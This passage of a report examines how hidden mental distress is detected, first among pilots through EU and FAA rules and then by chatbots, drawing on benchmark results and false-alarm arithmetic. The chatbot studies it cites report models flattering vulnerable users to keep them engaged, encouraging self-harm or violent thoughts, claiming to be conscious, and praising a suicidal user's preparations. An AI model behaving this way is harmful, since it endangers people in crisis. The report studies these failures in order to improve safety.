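The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042* (2018), adopted after the Germanwings crash, requires airlines to give all flight crew access to a "proactive and non-punitive support programme." This is broader than a substance misuse program. It must help crew recognize, cope with and overcome any problem that might affect their ability to fly safely, which could include divorce, debt or depression. The requirement took effect on February 14, 2021, after a delay during the pandemic.

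A pilot can contact a program directly, or someone else can refer them. The regulation makes confidentiality a precondition for an effective program, subject to national data protection law. The UK has kept the rule, and its aviation regulator, the CAA, publishes guidance on it. *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.215(b) Support programme* says that without the pilot's specific consent, airlines may receive only anonymous information, such as combined statistics, and may use it only to judge how well the program contributes to safety.

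Confidentiality is hardest to keep when a clearly unfit pilot refuses to stop flying. A peer who says nothing could put passengers at risk, but reporting the pilot to the airline might discourage others from using the program. A clear exception to confidentiality, explained to pilots before they talk, would at least let them know what they are risking. But pilots with the most dangerous symptoms might then stay away. Peer support already depends on their willingness to call, and the Germanwings co-pilot apparently never called.

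Under the regulation, inspectors test crew members for alcohol, and anyone who tests positive or refuses to cooperate must stop work. An airline that confirms a positive test for a psychoactive substance must inform the authorities, including the pilot's licensing authority. Europe thus combines compulsory tests for substances, which leave physical evidence, with voluntary and confidential help for problems that a test cannot detect. Airlines must also assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers, but that assessment cannot detect an illness that begins years later.

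The European aviation safety agency had until August 14, 2022 to produce a first review of how well these measures work. The effect of peer support is hard to measure, partly because of the privacy that makes pilots willing to use it. A rise in calls could mean that more pilots are ill or that more of them trust the service. To tell which, researchers would have to track what happened to the callers, and many callers would not want that.

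### Flying on antidepressants

A US pilot who starts taking an antidepressant must stop flying with the first dose, and again whenever the dose changes, as the NBAA (2025) explains. The pilot can then seek a special issuance. The FAA's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners* sets four main conditions:

- The pilot has mild to moderate depression, a related condition such as a depressed reaction to a stressful event, or a condition other than depression that the drug treats.
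- The pilot has been well for at least three months on a steady dose, without side effects that could affect flying.
- The pilot takes only one antidepressant, and it is on the FAA's list.
- The pilot has no history of psychosis, suicidal thoughts, electroconvulsive therapy or certain drug combinations.

An examiner with HIMS training then evaluates the pilot, even one who has never had a problem with alcohol, and the FAA decides each case individually. AVweb's *FAA Updates Antidepressant Protocol* reports that the agency cut the waiting period from six months to three in December 2025. The FAA has also gradually added more drugs to the list. An expert panel that the agency convened in late 2023 had found that approval could take more than a year, according to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026). The shorter wait should reduce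 that time, but the pilot must still go through the evaluation and the FAA's review afterward.

The condition about suicidal thoughts gives pilots a strong reason to deny ever having had them. Telling a doctor about them may create a record that rules out flying on medication, so the doctor may not hear about the most urgent symptom. The rules may also tempt pilots to stop a treatment that works. A pilot who stops taking the drug can apply for an ordinary certificate after 60 days with a favorable report from the treating doctor, sooner than one who stays on it.

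The FAA waits because psychiatric drugs generally act on the central nervous system and take some time to work, according to its guide for examiners. A pilot who still has symptoms must not fly, with or without medication. These precautions are reasonable, but the FAA has not explained how it chooses which drugs to allow. Aviation Week's *Point of Law* reports that when a pilot challenged the FAA's refusal to clear him while he was taking an antidepressant, the court noted that the agency had released no information about its criteria or process for approving these drugs.

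For the renewals that examiners can now handle themselves, the FAA's *AASI for Anxiety, Depression, and Related Conditions PATH* (2026) requires the pilot to see a treating clinician at least every six months and supply the notes. The examiner must send the case back to the FAA if anyone treating the pilot has concerns or new psychiatric symptoms appear, and must notify the agency of any significant decline in judgment or emotional stability.

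This resembles the regular follow-up that the Germanwings investigators recommended for pilots with a psychiatric history. A clinician who sees a pilot twice a year can compare the pilot's condition with earlier visits, which a co-pilot who doesn't know the pilot cannot do. But any new symptom can send the case back to the FAA, so even a pilot whose illness is already known has a reason to hide new symptoms from the clinician.

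### The John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act

On September 24, 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed a bill that would push the FAA to go further. Skeete writes in *John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act* that the bill is named after a student pilot who died by suicide, and that his family argues the current rules cause deaths by pressuring pilots to hide depression.

According to *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill* (Ryan, 2026), the bill would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical regulations and require it to review regularly whether to accept more drugs and treatments. The FAA would also have to consider letting specially trained examiners issue more certificates without its review. The bill authorizes up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028 to train more examiners and clear the backlog. Within two years, the FAA would have to adopt the applicable recommendations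 of its 2024 advisory committee on mental health or explain to Congress why it had not. A second bill that passed with it would require clear public guidance on which medications pilots may take.

Supporters of the bill argue that long delays punish people for being honest. Senator Tammy Duckworth, one of its sponsors, said that nobody's career should be at risk because they "simply sought the mental health care they need." Her co-sponsor, John Hoeven, said the delays keep qualified people off work during a shortage of pilots and air traffic controllers. The union that represents 17,000 American Airlines pilots supports both bills.

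Critics worry that allowing more drugs could endanger passengers if oversight does not keep up. The bill would not itself approve any drug. The Australian comparison of pilots on antidepressants with other pilots found no clear difference in accidents, but it counted only 33, too few to rule out a moderate increase in risk. Allowing more drugs would probably make flying safer where it brings secretly depressed pilots into treatment, but it may add some risk where it clears pilots who would otherwise have stayed on the ground. Nobody knows how many pilots are in each group.

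Giving examiners more authority would shorten the wait, but it would also place more trust in examinations that identify very little substance misuse. None of the bill's main provisions guarantees that a pilot who discloses an illness will keep flying or keep earning. The bill therefore offers less than the guarantee that many pilots in the French survey said would persuade them to report symptoms.

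The bill does not appear to have become law. The House passed a version in September 2025, but the Senate amended the text, so the House has to act again before the president can sign it. Darragh (2026) mentions only the Senate's vote in *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why*, published on November 3. No House vote on the amended bill was known as of early December.

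## Tests of detecting distress from text and usage

A doctor's or pilot's hidden illness is usually discovered because a colleague speaks up, an examiner finds it, or the person asks for help. A deployer instead has what users type, when they type it, and how both change over time.

| Signal | Who can observe it |
|---|---|
| Plain statements of crisis | Any deployer that can read the conversations |
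| Indirect remarks | The same deployers, if their software can interpret them |
| Change over weeks | A deployer that keeps a user's history under one account |
| Night use and session length | Any deployer that logs times; an employer can also compare them with work schedules |
| Typing speed and corrections | Only a deployer whose app or device records keystrokes |
| Reports from other people | An employer, through colleagues; a chatbot company or app maker only if it offers a way to report |

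Few published tests measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity. Most grade a chatbot's reply to a conversation. A poor reply may mean that the model failed to detect the danger, or that it detected the danger but responded badly, so these scores are only a rough guide to what detection software would catch.

### Plain statements

Models do best when the user states the danger outright. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes good results on suicidal posts, but warns that safety-critical assessments remain unreliable without human oversight.

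*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side, in which some users state the danger and others only imply it. For each conversation, a clinician revised an AI-drafted list of what a good reply should contain, and three AI judges checked the models' replies against it. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognizing the crisis. The best met 93.3% and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%, so a deployer's choice of model matters a great deal.

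In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing a crisis, it still left out at least one step for connecting the user with help. In a sample of 200 conversations with a missing step, the model mentioned some route to human help in 94.5%, though not always in its final reply.

Filters that block replies can also respond to the wrong thing. One model in the test returned no text in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that companies' filters catch overt danger, such as open talk of suicide, but are relatively insensitive to early warning signs. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but some of the writers work for Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

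### Indirect remarks

Many people who are unwilling to say they are in crisis mention it indirectly, by asking a hypothetical question, describing "a friend," or presenting their distress as a practical problem.

Chatbots tend to take the practical problem a user describes at face value. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) describes a small probe in which a child who was afraid to sleep in the dark hinted at feeling unsafe. Every chatbot tested mainly gave advice about sleep and comfort, and none raised the possibility that someone was harming the child. Chatbots might similarly give scheduling advice to an adult who describes exhaustion as a scheduling problem, although the probe did not include such a case.

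Hints that depend on culture are even harder to detect. Peart and colleagues cite simulated conversations of 15 exchanges in which users referred to suicide only through culturally specific allusions. GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%, so even GPT-5 missed or ignored the hints in most replies.

Specialists disagree about what such hints mean, which makes any score uncertain. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,003 indirect expressions of distress, mostly from Singaporean sources. Some are forum posts in their original wording, while AI models rewrote other material as chat messages, searches or answers to an intake form. Three clinicians and three peer supporters each labeled the same 30 cases for what the writer intended, why they wrote it and how to respond. Any two clinicians, or any two peer supporters, shared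 only about half of the labels that either had chosen.

The researchers built an automated imitation of each specialist instead of averaging these views, and scored AI systems against each one separately. The same replies from GPT 5.6 Terra fully satisfied one peer supporter's imitation in 64.8% of cases and another's in 90.5%, partly because some specialists asked for more than others. A deployer that advertises a single accuracy figure for indirect distress has therefore chosen whose judgment counts as correct, perhaps without realizing it.

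### Cues spread through a conversation

A remark about bad sleep is a weak sign of distress on its own, but a stronger one alongside lost appetite, canceled plans and missed work. Peart and colleagues tested whether models connect such remarks. With three community mental health workers in London, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and cooking with few ingredients. They added five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each at three levels of severity. In one version, the user mentions all five cues in the last message. In the other, the cues are spread out, with one in every fifth message.

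Two of the workers set the minimum acceptable response for each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. They expected nearly the same response whether the cues appeared together or separately. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026, and an AI judge classified the final replies.

| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | Suggested any support, cues spread out |
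|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Several models acknowledged the distress more often than the 3 to 6% suggests, as the last column shows. GPT-5.5 usually suggested support when the cues were spread out, but too weakly for the workers, who wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3, by contrast, failed to acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of conversations with spread-out cues, compared with 1% when the cues came together.

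The user's words were almost identical in both versions, so the spacing of the cues very probably caused the difference. It is less clear how well the results apply to the products people use, because the researchers tested the models without the instructions, memory and safety software that companies add, and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The user also follows a script, so if a model asks how they are, they reply with another question about dinner, when a real user might have answered.

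Evidence on longer conversations is weaker. Models in the DistressBench test scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations, but the conversations may have been harder. Nearly all of them had three user messages. The researchers also asked clinicians to mark the turn at which a reply became unsafe. Agreement was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers abandoned the analysis. Researchers cannot yet measure how early software detects that a conversation has gone wrong if clinicians cannot agree on when that happens.

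Rein and colleagues separately collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one Google model, and 18 contained at least one serious failure, most often flattery that kept the user engaged. The testers were trying to provoke failures, so this rate does not apply to ordinary users. *K-Bench* (2026) reports that VERA-MH, another benchmark, has 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns each but covers only suicide risk. Real histories can run to thousands of messages over many months.

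### Change over weeks, night use and typing

A deployer that keeps a user's history could compare the user with their own past rather than with other people. This should suit high performers, since a surgeon who writes better than the average user may still be writing worse than she did a few months earlier.

The results so far are modest. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) tests whether software can track the severity of depression across counseling sessions. Two methods that could use earlier sessions identified the direction of change correctly 64% and 70% of the time. People in counseling talk about their symptoms at length, so software would have much less evidence of distress from someone who mostly asks for help with spreadsheets.

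*OAK-Mind* (2026) describes a method that starts from one questionnaire about anxiety and depression, then uses phone and wearable data to infer whether the person has improved, stayed the same or got worse. If the person answers the questionnaire falsely, the method starts from a false baseline. Most chatbot companies also lack this sensor data.

Keeping the history is not enough either. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an assistant with memory in simulations built from 22 users' donated chat histories. Whether the assistant matched its support to the person's stage of recovery after a crisis varied with the type of crisis and the way the user communicated.

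The best evidence on usage comes from real chat histories. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) analyzed 187,093 conversations donated by 766 adults in the US, UK and Canada. Each participant filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire similar to the one used with airline pilots but without the question about suicidal thoughts. In total, 195 participants scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms.

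| Average per participant | Below the threshold | At or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| "I," "me" and similar words, per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 |

All four differences are too large to be likely by chance, but the groups overlap heavily. If night use followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen participant with symptoms would have a higher share of night use than a randomly chosen participant without them only about 60% of the time. Night use also has many innocent causes, such as shift work or caring for a baby. The gap was the same over the last 90 days as over the whole history, which for a typical participant covered about a year of active use, so it may reflect lasting habits more than a recent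 decline. The comparison between groups also does not show whether one person's night use rises as they become ill.

The number of conversations did not help identify people with symptoms, because the typical participant had 101 in that group and 106 in the other. The researchers also note that people with symptoms did not simply have longer conversations.

Sehgal and colleagues then tried to predict who was above the symptom threshold from participants' language alone. Given one person from each group, their best model would correctly pick the one above the threshold 59.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 48.7% of the people above the threshold, and 34.1% of its flags were correct, which works out to about 95 correct flags and 184 false ones. Flagging people at random would have been correct 25.5% of the time, so the model was only slightly better. The researchers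 conclude that it is too weak to justify silently screening private histories.

Their test used only counts of words and phrases, and a stronger model given whole conversations might do better. The test also left out times of use, which might also help. None of these studies measured typing speed or corrections.

### Reports from other people

A relative or colleague may know things that never appear in a chat. In Zane Shamblin's case, a report from his worried parents could have led someone at OpenAI to look at his messages, but only if the company had a way to receive the report and match it to his account.

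None of the chatbot tests included such reports, so the tests give no figure for their accuracy. As in medicine, people can report only what they notice, and some would not report even that. Reports would therefore help most when a family has seen a change that the user hides at work and in chats. A chatbot company would also have to guard against malicious reports, for instance from an abusive former partner who wants to know what the user has been writing.

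### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analyzed logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong, including one who died by suicide. The users or their families gave the researchers 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a user's belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel.

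The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for individual messages:

- Six describe flattery by the chatbot, such as telling users that their ideas have historic importance.
- Four describe romantic or friendly attachment, on either side.
- Eight concern suicide, self-harm or violence, including how the chatbot responded.
- Eight concern delusional content, such as claims that the chatbot is conscious.
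- Two record whether the user mentions isolation or a psychiatric diagnosis.

An AI model then applied the codes to every message. It matched the researchers' majority view on 77.9% of a test sample and, after correcting for chance, agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages (85%) that the model marked as suicidal or about self-harm, and 82 of the 133 (62%) that it marked as violent. They did not read all the remaining messages, so they don't know how many the model missed.

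Some messages predicted a longer conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be conscious, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. The two sides also reinforced each other. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious.

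The researchers could not tell from these patterns who was getting worse, because they had no diagnoses or measurements of the users' health over time. A long conversation might be a symptom of decline, a cause of further decline, or unrelated to it. They also had no comparison group of healthy users, many of whom presumably flirt with chatbots or discuss machine consciousness without coming to harm. Moore and colleagues say that their codes cannot separate delusional logs from others.

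The logs suggest that a deployer should examine its chatbot's replies as well as users' messages. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart. One passage gives 17%, probably by mistake, since the chart shows nearly the same figure for how often the chatbot discouraged violence. A deployer can check for replies like these without guessing at the user's state of mind.

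These 19 people had told the chatbot a great deal, often over thousands of messages. If a doctor used a chatbot mainly for work, few of the 28 codes would apply to her messages, however ill she was.

### Simulated users and the result about income

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, GPT-5 wrote five new stories for each of 24 kinds of person, defined by age, gender and income, which produced 2,160 scenarios. GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages, which began with ordinary chat and became more alarming in stages.

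Four models replied, for a total of 157,054 turns. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference. Excluding the opening small talk, 53% of replies improved the situation and 37% worsened it. GPT-5 did far better than the other three, though the judge, which comes from the same company, may have favored it.

The models did poorly at the beginning of the scenarios. Their average performance was worse only in the extreme final stage of the homicide scenarios. More than half of the harmful replies (54.8%) came in the first two stages, when the signs were still faint. In one scenario, a user in a suicidal crisis described putting household papers and passwords in order for a niece, and Google's Gemma 3 praised this as practical and responsible.

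One result seems directly relevant to high performers. Replies to low-income users had 29% higher odds of being helpful than replies to high-income users, and replies to middle-income users had 27% higher odds. If other factors were equal, about 55% of clearly good or bad replies to high-income users would be good, compared with about 61% for the other two groups. This difference alone does not establish that chatbots overlook distress in successful people.

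The experiment cannot support that conclusion. The researchers had GPT-5 write separate stories for each income group instead of sending the same messages under different incomes, so the wealthy characters may have had different problems or described them less openly. The judge also read a description of each scenario that included the person's background, and may have graded replies to wealthy users more strictly. Either would produce a gap even if the models treated everyone alike.

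The estimate's margin of error is also probably too small. It is about what it would be if all 125,715 replies in the analysis were independent, but they came from 2,160 stories based on 18 cases. Even if the estimate is accurate, the effect is minor. Age, gender and income together explained 3.1% of the variation in results, while the choice of model, type of harm and stage of the crisis explained nearly all the rest.

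A fairer test would change only one detail of a post. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) did this with identity by adding a line such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant" to the same post. One of its posts describes a person who always supported everyone else and lied to a therapist. Adding "I'm a surgeon" to posts like that would show whether a model takes distress less seriously when it comes from someone successful. High income would still be a weak proxy for concealment, since many people hide their problems and many discuss them openly, whether they are rich or poor.

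### The people missing from the data

Most of these tests use what people wrote to label them as in crisis or not, so anyone who hides a crisis completely is either left out or labeled as not in crisis.

In simulations, the designers invent the user's crisis and make sure the user shows signs of it. For example, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) instructs its simulated users to let harmful thoughts slip out in an aside or a loaded question. This is more realistic than having them announce those thoughts, but every simulated user who follows the instructions still leaves a clue. A real person in crisis may leave none, so a model could score 100% on such a test and still be unable to detect that person.

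In tests on real messages, the labeling rules can exclude people who conceal their distress. *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, a 2026 study of posts about well-being, has raters score only distress that the author admits to in the first person. A post about trying to help a depressed friend counts as no distress, which is usually right but is wrong when the "friend" is really the author. The rules in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which analyzes 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI, allow raters to discount an ambiguous remark if the user has "protective factors" and denies any thoughts about death. Protective factors usually include close family and similar supports, so a successful person who denies such thoughts fits the rule well. Yet the hospital charts described earlier show that a denial does not prove someone is safe.

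Mislabeling inflates the scores, and a detector trained on these labels also learns to classify people who conceal a crisis as healthy. If the detector flags one of them anyway, perhaps because of a change in sleep, the test records a false alarm, and the company training it may adjust the software to prevent similar flags.

Asking experts to judge the conversations does not solve the problem, because they see the same text. Even clinicians who meet the person are often wrong. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact.

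Sehgal and colleagues came closest to avoiding this flaw. They took their labels from a questionnaire rather than the chats, so a participant could be labeled depressed without ever mentioning it to ChatGPT. Their result, only slightly better than guessing, is therefore more relevant to hidden distress than the 96.1% for explicit statements, although the two figures measure different things. But their participants agreed to share their chat histories, which people hiding distress are unlikely to do, and some may also have understated their symptoms on the questionnaire. Labels from later medical records, like those in the study of US soldiers' suicide attempts, would depend less on what people admit.

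### A physician whose work stays good

An imaginary hospital physician uses the same chatbot account for ten weeks. Her requests are clear and her medical reasoning is sound throughout. The table shows what software might detect if she mentions her troubles only in passing.

| Week | What she asks for | What she adds in passing | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of new guidelines, early in the evening | Nothing | None |
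| 3 | A template for discharge letters | She is slow tonight because she isn't sleeping | One weak cue |
| 5 | An email declining a dinner invitation | She has stopped seeing people outside work | Two cues, if the software connects them |
| 6 | Help with statistics, at 3 a.m. on four nights | Nothing | A change in her usual hours |
| 8 | Edits to a conference proposal | She can't see the point of planning past spring | Hopelessness, and three connected cues |
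| 10 | A teaching plan for new doctors | Nothing | No new cue |

A detector for plain statements of distress is the most accurate kind, but it would never flag her. One that assesses each message separately could realistically flag her only in week 8, and it might well classify her remark as ordinary tiredness. Software that compares her with her own past could flag a change in week 6, but a month of night shifts would trigger the same flag. If her hospital ran the assistant, it could rule out night shifts by checking her schedule, but the chatbot company would have to ask her.

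The remarks make the strongest case when taken together, and that case becomes strong in week 8. An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology, whose list Peart and colleagues describe, treats hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep as reasons to contact a mental health professional. It recommends immediate help only for signs such as threatening suicide or talking about death, and the physician has shown none of those. A chatbot could reasonably mention what it has noticed, ask how she is and suggest that she talk to someone, but calling the police would be out of proportion.

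Even that response requires a model that can connect the remarks. In the London test, the models could see all five cues in one conversation, and four of the six still rarely responded strongly enough. The physician's three remarks are in separate chats over five weeks, so an assistant that cannot see earlier chats will treat each remark as the first.

Her colleagues are unlikely to supply the missing information, since her work is still good and may be the last thing to decline. Many tired doctors who are not in crisis would also make these three remarks in ten weeks, which would lower the share of flags that are correct. If she had kept the remarks to herself, the deployer would have only four late nights as evidence.

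## How many alarms would be false

A detector that is right about 99% of the users who are not in crisis sounds reliable, but on a service as large as ChatGPT it would still flag about 12 million of them by mistake every week. The share of flags that are correct, the positive predictive value, follows from the other three quantities:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

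The first product is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly, and the second is the share it flags by mistake. When very few users are in crisis, the detector could wrongly flag almost anyone, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the earlier estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company had 1.2 billion weekly users in all by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the rate still holds and applies to all of them, 1.8 million people a week show such signs. The company did not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity with the estimate, so the accuracy figures in this table are assumptions.

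| Detector | Correct flags a week | False flags a week | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1.62 million | 11.98 million | 12% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1.62 million | 1.20 million | 57% |
| 60% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1.08 million | 1.20 million | 47% |

The third row is more realistic than the second. A company usually raises specificity by requiring stronger evidence before the software flags anyone, so the software misses more people in crisis. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

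For rarer conditions, an even larger share of flags would be false. The company estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 840,000 people. If a detector had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about 6% of its flags for these conditions would be correct.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain for the same reason. If OpenAI's counting method wrongly included one user in every 1,000, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the total, and the true rate would be about 0.05%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

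The assumed 90% sensitivity may be too high. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. The software may have detected the danger without triggering an alert, so the test measured the whole alert system rather than detection alone.

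### Adding human reviewers

A company can have people check the flags before it acts on them. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the correct flags in the first row of the table and rejected 95% of the false ones, 1.54 million correct flags and 0.60 million false ones would remain, so 72% would be correct. The reviewers would also wrongly dismiss 81,000 people in crisis.

At five minutes a case, checking 13.6 million flags would take 1.13 million hours a week, or about 28,000 people each reviewing for 40 hours. Raising the software's specificity to 99.9% would cut that to about 5,900 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the group that reviewed ChatGPT messages as tiny and unable to keep up. OpenAI aims to finish human review of trusted contact alerts within an hour, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026),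 but that feature produces far fewer cases because it covers only people who have signed up for it.

The 72% also depends on reviewers and software making unrelated mistakes. They read the same words, so a convincing piece of fiction or a bleak joke may mislead both. If reviewers rejected only half of the false flags instead of 95%, 20% of the remaining flags would be correct.

### An employer with 2,000 staff

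At the same base rate, an employer with 2,000 staff would have three people in crisis in a typical week. The detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would usually flag two or all three of them, along with about 20 staff who were not in crisis. Checking every case would take less than two hours, so staffing is not the obstacle it is for OpenAI. The difficulty is that the reviewer would be reading colleagues' private messages.

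Weekly false alarms also add up. If they fell on staff at random, about 41% of the employees who stayed well all year would be flagged at least once. In practice, they would probably fall repeatedly on the same few people, such as a hospital psychiatrist who uses the assistant to draft notes about suicidal patients. Most staff would avoid false alarms, but those few would be under constant suspicion because of their work.

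The base rate comes from people who chose to confide in ChatGPT, and staff would probably tell an employer's AI assistant less. If only one of the three wrote anything revealing, there would be about 22 false flags for each correct one.

### People who write nothing revealing

OpenAI's estimate counts only people who wrote something explicit, so it does not cover users who only hinted at suicidal thoughts or discussed nothing but work. The company separately estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of such thoughts, but this does not show how many people sent them. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that signals can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in ordinary conversations.

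The number of people in crisis must therefore be higher than the number who say so, but nobody knows by how much. In the anonymous survey of airline pilots described earlier, 4.1% had recently had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, about 27 times OpenAI's rate. Concealment may not explain most of that difference, because the survey asked about passing thoughts over two weeks, while OpenAI counts signs of a plan or intent over one week.

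Suppose that for each of the 1.8 million people who reveal a crisis, another person hides one completely. The detector would still flag 1.62 million of those who reveal it, but that would now be 45% of everyone in crisis. Some misses are easier to fix than these. When ChatGPT fails to block content it should have blocked, the software has usually underestimated how serious the content is, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. A lower threshold can correct that, but it cannot help with people whose messages look the same as everyone else's, because the software would flag them only as often as it flags people who are well.

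At 99% specificity, the detector would flag 1% of the hidden group, or 18,000 people, by chance. Lowering specificity to 95% would raise that to 90,000 but would also produce about 60 million false flags. Finding more of the hidden group would require a different kind of evidence, such as a change in sleep, a relative's report or an answer to a direct question.

A company that studies only its own flags would not notice that people were hiding crises, because about 12% of the flags would be correct whether half of the people in crisis hid it or none did.

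### The record of predicting suicide

Health services have tried for years to identify patients at risk of suicide from their medical records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 statistical models tested on more than 14 million people. Most models separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients well, but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

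Newer methods have not solved this problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82% and specificity from 91 to 95%, depending on the outcome and the type of study. The models flagged people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide 6.5 to 9.9 times as often as other people. This number is the likelihood ratio, or sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. The detector assumed for ChatGPT has a ratio of 90, which is at least nine times as high.

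Spittal and colleagues then calculated how a model with a ratio of 10 would perform in different populations.

| Population | Outcome within a year | Base rate | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | Suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Patients discharged after self-harm | Suicide | 2% | 17% |
| Patients discharged after self-harm | Further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The model is equally good at telling people apart in all three rows, and only the base rate changes. At OpenAI's 0.15%, about 1.5% of its flags would be correct.

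A supplier's advertised accuracy figure can mislead if self-harm was more common in the test sample than it is among the deployer's users. In one of the pooled studies, of 600 children treated in emergency departments, 90% of flags were correct (the positive predictive value). But 47% of the children had harmed themselves, because the researchers had selected such cases to compare with others. With the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 0.15%.

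A mediocre model can also be useful when the base rate is high. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of emergency department patients, 30.7% of those in the highest-risk quarter attempted suicide within a month. The model's likelihood ratio was only about 3, but roughly 12% of all the patients attempted suicide that month. Patients' own answers also predicted attempts better than their records did, although that advantage depends on patients answering honestly. Even in ordinary mental health clinics, the rates are much lower. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 5.4% of patients scoring in the top 5% for risk attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide.

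Researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Spittal and colleagues consider them too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and want hospitals to assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They found 167 models, only 14 of them tested on new groups of patients, but five of those 14 performed well. They cite the argument that services with limited resources must prioritize somehow, and that without a model they rely on a clinician's subjective judgment.

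The two positions are closer than they seem. A model may help a clinician decide which of two known patients to see first and still be useless for searching a whole population, which is what a chatbot company would be doing.

Suicide prediction is also harder than detecting a crisis. Detection relies on what a user says about the present, whereas a predicted death may never happen, partly because treatment prevents it. Some of the people counted as false alarms in these studies badly needed help and survived. The low figures are therefore good reason to doubt predictions of death from chat logs, but they underestimate how well software could recognize a suicide plan that a user has already stated.

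### What each mistake costs a high performer

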